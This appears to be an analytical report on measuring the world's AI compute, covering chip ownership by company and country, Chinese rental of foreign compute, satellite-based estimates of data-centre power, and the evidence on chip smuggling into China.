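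Simple ownership rules can also go out of date. Counting every TPU as Google's was safe until the end of 2025, but Anthropic then ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. An estimator who kept the old rule would count all of those chips as Google's, and Google is already the company closest to a majority.

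### From owners to countries

Epoch AI's ownership data do not record where the chips are located. The American share of 72% since 2022 and the Chinese share of 10% come from a separate dataset, AI Chip Imports, which Epoch built from customs and production data and introduced in October 2026.

Customs records are hard to use for locating AI chips because most chips cross borders inside other products. A chip made in Taiwan may travel to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a server, and then by truck to Texas. Customs officers record it as a processor at the first border and as part of a computer at the second. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, uses separate international codes for the two. Countries imported $304 billion of goods under the first code in 2023 and $35 billion under the second. An estimate based only on the first code would place the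 chip in Mexico, and one that added both codes without subtracting Mexico's exports would count it twice.

*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that around $50 billion of America's net chip imports arrive inside other goods, compared with $40 billion imported as chips. Those figures cover chips of every kind, but AI servers take the same routes. Mexico now supplies roughly a quarter of America's AI-related imports, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*.

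Even a correct trade record doesn't show which chips a server contains. A shipment worth $3 million might be one rack of 72 new Nvidia chips, or a larger number of ordinary servers with no AI chips. To convert a shipment's value to H100e, an estimator has to assume what is inside and what it cost. The exporting and importing countries may also report different amounts for the same trade, as Malaysia and China do for servers.

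The American share of new compute has risen since 2024, which the average since 2022 doesn't show. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's import data, puts the share at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average.

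American companies also own a lot of compute abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, reports that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Comparing the two datasets gives a rough estimate of how much compute American companies own in other countries. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the United States received 62% of the compute sold before 2025 and 72% of the compute sold that year, it had about 13.8 million. In that case, these companies had nearly 2 million H100e abroad, and more if anyone else owned chips in the United States. The errors in both datasets are large enough to halve or double this figure.

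### Is agreement between two flawed methods evidence?

An older estimate of the American share comes from a different method. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for large AI computing clusters and listed about 500. The United States had around 75% of the computing power on the list, and China about 15%. The researchers estimated that the list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

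With coverage this low, the true American share could be almost anything. Suppose the list covered 15% of the world's capacity and 75% of that was American. The American share of the world's capacity would then be about 11% if every unlisted machine were foreign, and about 96% if every one were American. The 75% figure is informative only if the unlisted machines resemble the listed ones, which is doubtful because American companies like to announce large clusters, while Chinese owners have grown more secretive. A research note from the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as minimums for this reason.

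The customs data and the supercomputer list both put the United States far ahead, but their headline figures of 72% and 75% are close mostly by coincidence, because they describe different periods. Pilz and colleagues measured the situation in early 2025, when almost all the chips had been sold in the years for which Banyan Hill gives an American share of 60% to 63%. For the same date, the supercomputer list would give an American share more than 10 percentage points higher than the customs data, roughly as expected if American clusters were easier to find.

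Agreement between two estimates is stronger evidence when the same error is unlikely to affect both. A list of data centres compiled from press reports would miss a secret American one, but customs records would still cover its chips, so agreement between estimates from these two sources would be some evidence that they are right. It would be much weaker evidence if both estimates started from the same sales figures.

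ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up every source of supply. Another of its writers estimated how much compute China's models would need and reached almost the same number. The two writers didn't compare results until both had finished. ChinaTalk admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. They are much closer to each other than the accuracy of the methods would lead us to expect, so some of the agreement must be luck. The agreement makes a total of 10 million less likely, but it doesn't show that 2.8 million is a better estimate than 2.3 million.

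### Who uses the chips

Ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents separate estimates of chip use by five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
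| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, which is 31% of all the chips sold. Their share of the chips running is 38% if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two.

OpenAI's figure has the best support of the four large ones. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into 1.74 million H100e. The documentation also reaches a similar estimate, 1.64 million, by applying market rents to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the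 spending method requires guessing how fast spending grew within each year.

The main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo from OpenAI, a competitor, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, since it rents many TPUs and Trainium chips, or it may have gained most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI widens its interval for Anthropic in case the memo is biased.

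Google's total is reasonably well known, but outsiders can't see how it divides its chips between Google DeepMind, its cloud customers and products such as search. The interval for Google DeepMind therefore runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. The same problem applies to Meta, which also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

The user is also not always clear. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips, which may provide up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI uses directly. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's figure because OpenAI did not pay for them, but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's figure because Anthropic does pay. How the chips are counted matters less than whether the developer could use them for other work, which it may not be able to do when a cloud company operates them.

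Some chips are also sublet. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. The neocloud owns the chips, but Microsoft's customer decides what to run on them. An actor that rented a large share of the world's compute this way would own none of those chips and might not appear in any dataset of owners.

### How much do Chinese companies rent abroad?

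American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but for years the rules let them rent the same chips in other countries. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 B200s (about 38,000 H100e), according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which is most of the chips' working life.

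Nobody publishes the total amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, using entirely different methods for the lower and upper bounds.

For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. She subtracts chips sold to China and chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, which leaves about 16 million. She then subtracts what American AI developers use at cloud companies, which leaves about 11 million. After an adjustment for the owners in "Other", roughly 9 million could be for rent. This is the market open to Chinese customers, who could rent all of it only by outbidding every other customer, including banks, universities and start-ups.

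The lower bound of 670,000 comes from journalists' reports of particular Chinese rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this bound if the reports are accurate. It could be lower, though, because a newspaper may report a deal before the chips arrive. The number of unreported deals also can't be worked out from the reported ones. ChinaTalk's analysts separately estimated about 1 million using a Monte Carlo simulation.

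If the upper bound were correct, Chinese companies would have been using half of the world's 20 million H100e: about 1 million that they owned and another 9 million that they rented. This is very unlikely because of the cost. At the rents that Epoch AI assumes for 2025, $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for the newer Blackwell chips, 9 million H100e would cost between $93 billion and $158 billion a year. OpenAI's whole cloud bill was $16.3 billion. Spending that much would have been hard to miss in the cloud companies' accounts. By the same calculation, 670,000 H100e would cost $7 billion to $12 billion a year, which several large Chinese companies could pay between them.

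Newer evidence points to growth since then, though not to anything near 9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* mentions a deal in which Tencent rents 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If these are Blackwells, the contract covers about 250,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk now estimates that about a fifth of China's compute is rented, down from more than a third in its April 2026 estimate. The revision came with a new model of China's compute, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies gave up rented chips. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100e.

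On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that could make this market easier to measure. According to ChinaTalk, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule classifies subsidiaries by their ultimate parent company, and treats a data centre as a possible violator if its operator will not answer questions about its customers. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent chips.

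Asian cloud companies that had counted on Chinese customers have quickly begun looking for American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rent for a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October. If the companies find American customers, a large amount of compute will pass from Chinese to American users without changing the figures for owners or countries.

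## What can power use and satellite images reveal?

Most of the estimates so far start from revenue, prices and trade records rather than from the data centres themselves. A running chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and a large data centre needs a lot of machinery, usually outdoors, to remove that heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how to work back from the machinery to the electricity, and from there to the chips.

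The calculation depends on IT power, the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

### From a photograph to megawatts

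The first step is to find the site. Epoch AI usually learns of one from a company announcement, a news report or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land, where they recognised buildings of the same design as those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park.

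From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. To tell them apart, the researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all close to the same building. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

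Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans are good predictors of how much heat it can remove. Multiplying this capacity by the number of units, then dividing by a "cooling overhead" because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, gives an estimate of IT power. This is multiplied by another factor to get the power of the whole facility. The factor is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, unless there is better evidence.

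At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a combined water flow of up to 144,480 gallons a minute, which is 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Few estimates are that close. According to the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the units. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the model with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look a little more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference figures after finding larger errors.

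Epoch AI expects its estimate of any one site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. So if the estimate is 500 MW, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true figure is between 360 and 700 MW.

Adding up many sites reduces the error only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose a company has 20 sites of equal size, and each estimate has this 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4. If the errors were independent, the company's total would be within about 8% of the truth 80% of the time. But companies reuse designs, so an analyst who misreads one building may misread all 20 in the same way. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which need a different model, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an implausible figure for a building of that size.

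Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

An estimator converts power into a number of chips by dividing IT power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. An H100 is rated at 700 W but needs about 1,472 W of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. A B200 needs 2,080 W but provides 2.53 H100e. One megawatt of IT power can therefore support about 680 H100e if the chips are H100s, or about 1,220 if they are B200s.

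The estimator often has to guess which chips are inside a data center. Epoch AI infers this from the owner's purchases, assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes a Microsoft data hall that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s.

The table shows how much compute per megawatt can vary. It uses published estimates, except that it counts each of CoreWeave's chips as one H100e.

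| Site or company | Date | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus, China | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| CoreWeave, all sites | end of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 694 |
| Colossus 1 | June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 812 |
| Stargate Abilene | spring 2026 | 510,000 | 590 MW | 864 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |

By these figures, Abilene provides 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. Someone who knew only that a site had 590 MW would estimate 510,000 H100e from Abilene's ratio, or 281,000 from Horinger's.

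Part of the difference comes from the chips, since Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C while Abilene uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If the 170 MW is the capacity with every rack full, filling the empty ones would raise Horinger's ratio to about 627 H100e per megawatt.

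Abilene's ratio is also oddly low for a site full of Blackwell chips. About 200,000 B200s would provide 510,000 H100e and need only about 420 MW of IT power. The 590 MW that Epoch AI calls "IT power" is probably the total for the facility. It is almost exactly four times Epoch AI's final figure of 147 MW of total facility power per building, and dividing it by the usual factor of 1.4 gives 421 MW. In that case, Abilene has about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power, close to Colossus 2 and two and a half times as much as Horinger. Confusing the two kinds of power can therefore cause as large an error as misjudging the cooling.

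### What CoreWeave's disclosures add

The cloud company CoreWeave had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* (2025), which summarised the company's filing to go public. A year earlier it had 53,000 chips and 70 MW. It therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 MW during 2024, or 1,472 W per chip. Nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s, which use the same amount of power.

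Epoch AI's own model gives 1,454 W per chip, about 1% less than this figure. That is the 1,275 W per chip that a server needs, plus 14% for other computing equipment.

The comparison also suggests that CoreWeave's 290 MW did not include cooling. If it had, with the usual factor of 1.4, each new chip would have had only about 1,050 W of IT power, which is less than the server alone needs per chip.

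For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which grew by 490 MW to a total of 850 MW. That much new power could support 333,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 596,000 if they were all B200s. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, which narrows the 90% interval to 508,000–556,000 H100e. The interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the chance that CoreWeave bought a different mix.

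Adding the chips from earlier years gives about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. (The total of 852,000 given earlier also includes chips waiting for power.) As a check, Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's 850 MW by Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per MW and got 734,000, which is about 6% lower. But if Abilene's 590 MW includes cooling, its ratio is based on facility power while CoreWeave's 850 MW is IT power, and the two estimates are close only by coincidence.

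### The dispute over Colossus 2

Satellite images can also help check what companies say about their own sites. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that the company's Colossus 2 data centre was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI disagreed, posting that the site would probably not reach 1 GW until May and that its cooling could not support 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. The satellite evidence indicated only about 350 MW of cooling, according to the technology site ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) ("Elon Musk has exaggerated again").

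xAI does not appear to have replied publicly. ITC.ua mentions an answer from the company's chatbot, Grok, which acknowledged that the launch might be happening in stages, but that isn't a company statement.

Better evidence came from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, which described a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell chips with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets this figure as server power, which implies 239 MW of IT power. It dates the cluster to October 2025 and finds no additional chips operating in its image from 13 January, four days before Musk's post. Even with cooling and other overheads, the site would have needed only about 335 MW.

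The filing also supports an earlier estimate based on cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 chillers on the site in August 2025. It estimated that they could remove about 200 MW of heat, enough to cool roughly 110,000 Blackwell chips, which is the number SpaceX later gave.

A second cluster had raised the site's estimated IT power to 490 MW by April 2026, and the estimate for mid-June was 946 MW. The June figure is less certain. SpaceX had described at least 220,000 further chips as the next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI inferred from the equipment on the site that they were running. Epoch AI also estimated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both below its June estimate.

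Epoch AI's own forecasts were also too optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. If Epoch AI's later estimates are right, the site passed that level between early April and mid-June.

Like Musk, the developer Khazna has announced progress early. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, compared such announcements with satellite images in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An image from earlier in April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. What looked like the steel framework was still not quite complete in August.

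When used to estimate compute shares, such announcements are more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed majority. Crediting Colossus 2 with 550,000 Blackwell chips in January 2026 would have added about 1.1 million H100e that were not yet running.

### Can electricity statistics check the world total?

If chip makers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, the chips should also have affected the world's electricity use. An H100 can draw 700 W. A B200 can draw 1,200 W, or about 475 W per H100e, so a reasonable range for the whole stock is 500 to 700 W per H100e. Doubling this to include servers, networks and cooling gives a total of 20 to 28 GW with every chip at full power. If only 12 to 16 million H100e were running, the total would be 12 to 22 GW.

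The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 GW. Based on sales, the world had an estimated 6.7 million or so H100e at the end of that year, enough to draw 7 to 9 GW. That is well below the total for data centres, but the draw from a much larger number of chips would be too. If AI chips had used all 47 GW, there would have been 34 to 47 million H100e, five to seven times the sales estimate.

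The true number must be far below that limit, because ordinary servers for websites and company databases also use a lot of electricity. But the IEA's total doesn't show how much they use. A 10% error in that total would equal the power use of 3.4 to 4.7 million H100e, at least half of all the AI compute sold by then. The IEA's figure is also a yearly average, while the chip calculation assumes full power. Electricity statistics can therefore rule out a huge error in the estimate of the world's AI compute, but not an error of a few million H100e.

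Records from a single utility can miss a site completely. In May 2026, Colossus 2 took no power from the local utility, according to the market-data firm Cleanview. It relied on gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Satellite images showed about 59 of them, with a total capacity of around 1.3 GW.

### What satellite images miss

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. When the database began in November 2025, its 13 American sites covered about 15%. Researchers usually know from sales data which companies own much of the remaining compute, but they haven't linked it to particular buildings.

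The database also can't provide an independent world total. Epoch AI calculates the database's coverage by comparing the sites with its own estimate of total chip sales, so an error in that estimate would change the coverage percentage. The ownership figures for xAI come from the same data, so the database can't be used to check them.

Epoch AI deliberately omits many smaller sites from its database. In the United States, it generally includes only sites that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete. It uses a lower threshold abroad and mostly leaves out facilities that opened before 2024.

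CoreWeave shows how much compute can be in small sites. At the end of 2024, it had 360 MW spread over 32 data centres, an average of 11 MW each. A year later, it had more than 850 MW across 43 data centres, or about 20 MW each, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A table that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2026 lists one CoreWeave site with 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and another with 43,000 two months later. Together, they had only about a tenth of the company's 781,000 H100e. CoreWeave's disclosures revealed the rest, but a private company does not have to publish similar information.

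A much larger owner could spread its chips in the same way. Fifty sites of 80 MW each, all below the American threshold, would provide about 4.9 million H100e if filled with B200s, nearly as much as Google owned at the end of 2025. The fifty construction projects would still leave permits and other traces, but someone would have to connect them to the same owner.

Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, yet they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. The Federation of American Scientists says smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive visible features. A substation beside a data centre may also supply a neighbour, so its size is a poor guide to the data centre's power. A government could exploit these gaps, as the section on undisclosed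 holdings discusses.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. Its study isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because the author had helped analyse images for Epoch AI's database. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI's calculations gave anything from 200 to 500 MW, according to the study, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) now gives 340 MW of IT power.

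It is also hard to tell whether a finished hall is in use. Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building could remove, but the chips may arrive months after the equipment does. At Horinger, Epoch AI looks for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and blurred colours around the fans, a sign that they are turning. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May the fans were turning, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational. These signs show that a building is active, but not whether half of its racks are empty.

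Thermal images may help, because working equipment warms the building and its surroundings. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful differences in heat, but its study didn't test this.

The owner is often harder to identify than the building. Epoch AI's table from around mid-2026 lists no owner or user for the data-centre developer DayOne's Nusajaya site, which Epoch estimates had about 280,000 H100e in January. It also lists neither for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where Epoch expected 3.5 million H100e by late 2027. When the owner is unknown, the amount of compute is also less certain, because the owner's purchases are often the best clue to which chips are inside.

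## How many chips have been smuggled, and how good is the number?

Smuggled chips are part of the world total, but Epoch AI's ownership data don't count them as China's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

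The estimate covers chips that physically entered China in breach of American export controls, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. This gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

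Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways and averages the results. One estimate uses indictments and press investigations that describe diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain outside China. The other uses reporters' interviews with people who resell the chips inside China, where selling them is legal.

### What is charged and what is proven

The estimate of diverted chips starts from a list of a dozen cases, covering about 157,000 chips with computing power equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

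In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales executive and a contractor. They allege that the three arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing servers on to China. The prosecutors specifically claim that only $510 million worth of these servers reached China, but also allege that the defendants and their brokers diverted "most of the servers" there. The case is still in court. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, assuming that half of the chips were B200s. With the same mix, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e.

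The evidence against Megaspeed is that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as a possible diversion. The missing chips may be in a warehouse or with another buyer, so Epoch's simulation lets the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000.

Later reports add to the suspicion but don't establish how many chips were smuggled. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a Financial Times investigation in which unnamed sources said many of Megaspeed's processors went on to China. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary reportedly found racks with no chips in them. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful.

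Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a much larger claim, that a Megaspeed executive helped move 240,000 chips into China, almost five times the gap in the inventory. The reported $7.5 billion also exceeds the $4.6 billion of Megaspeed imports in trade records, so supporting the claim would require evidence of other importers or other records.

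The US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026 but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They also said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

The April list does not include a newer case in Taiwan. Prosecutors there allege that nine people arranged exports of 130 servers with B300 chips, and that 74 of the servers reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 servers would amount to about 1,500 H100e.

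The table shows each case's legal status and the amount involved. Hao Global is the only case on the April list whose number Epoch AI attributes to a plea deal.

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Amount | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | plea deal | 1,776 chips | 1,776 |
| Taiwanese case, servers that reached China | charged, still in court | 74 servers | about 1,500 |
| Supermicro, servers specifically placed in China | charged, still in court | $510 million | about 29,000 |
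| Supermicro, all sales to the intermediary | charged, still in court | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | under investigation, no charges announced | 50,000 missing chips | 0 to 111,000 |

### How much goes undetected?

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by dividing the compute diverted in known cases by a detection rate, the fraction of all smuggling that has become public. At the median rate of 25%, each H100e that Epoch AI accepts as diverted adds four to the estimated total.

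Dividing the full 282,000 H100e alleged by 25% would give 1.1 million, about twice the diversion side's median of 530,000. The median is lower because the model discounts the allegations. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro sales and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and it assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. At a 25% rate, a median of 530,000 implies that about 130,000 H100e remain after these discounts, less than half of the alleged amount.

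The table shows both starting points at different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if about 130,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

The table includes a 60% row because Epoch AI describes its assumption inconsistently. The main text gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Switching between the two upper bounds changes the low end of the total by about 60,000 H100e. It hardly affects the high end, which depends on the 10% lower bound that both intervals share. A detection rate of 5%, which is unlikely under the model, would give a total of 2.6 million H100e.

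The 25% is based on detection rates for other crimes. Research suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling leaves financial records, and because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, they linked the shipment to a network they suspected of an attempt in June, and they linked at least five cases to the same syndicate.

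Other evidence suggests that luck and politics affect how much becomes public. Taiwanese authorities came across the server case during a drug investigation. A source told CBS News that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). If that is true, officials knew of smuggling that no public list includes, and the rate at which smuggling becomes public, which this calculation depends on, is lower than the rate at which officials detect it.

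The method is also very sensitive to single cases. The Supermicro indictment accounts for half of the alleged compute, so without it the same calculation would have given roughly half the total. With a fixed detection rate, each new case adds about four times its own size to the estimate. But a new case is also a sign that detection works, so an estimator could reasonably respond by raising the assumed rate.

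Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. That confidence depends partly on the resale evidence, because the diversion estimate alone leaves about a one-in-five chance of a total below 300,000. We get that probability by fitting a smooth curve to the diversion estimate's 90% interval, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Counting the sellers in China

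The resale side of the estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports that year included a count.

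Sales per vendor are much less certain. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. The upper limit rises to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that buyers had spent over $1 billion on smuggled chips and that one vendor had sold almost $400 million worth.

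In a simplified version of the 2024 calculation, the middle of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and companies arrange the rest themselves, so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000. Before that division, multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

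The full model avoids such extremes by giving each vendor its own sales figure, plus a random factor that all vendors share. The range would be too narrow if every vendor's sales varied independently, because high and low figures would mostly cancel, and too wide if all vendors had the same sales. The resale-side estimate for both years together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

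Vendors' accounts of their own sales may be biased. A broker may advertise servers he doesn't yet have, and two brokers may advertise the same ones. A chip that passes from one vendor to another could also be counted twice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, whose stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

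### What averaging does to the interval

In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI draws one total from the diversion side and one from the resale side. It then takes a weighted average, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The result has a narrower interval than either side's total. If the draws are independent, both exceed the top of their 90% intervals in only one run in 400, so an extreme figure from one side is usually averaged with an ordinary figure from the other.

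Epoch AI doesn't publish the exact weights, but we can approximate its result by giving diversion 60% of the weight and assuming that both sides follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. Averaging independent draws then gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval close to the published one. The last row of the table uses the same weight and distributions, but the errors on the two sides rise and fall together.

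| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion side alone | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale side alone | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Published average | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average if the errors are fully shared | about 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.8 million |

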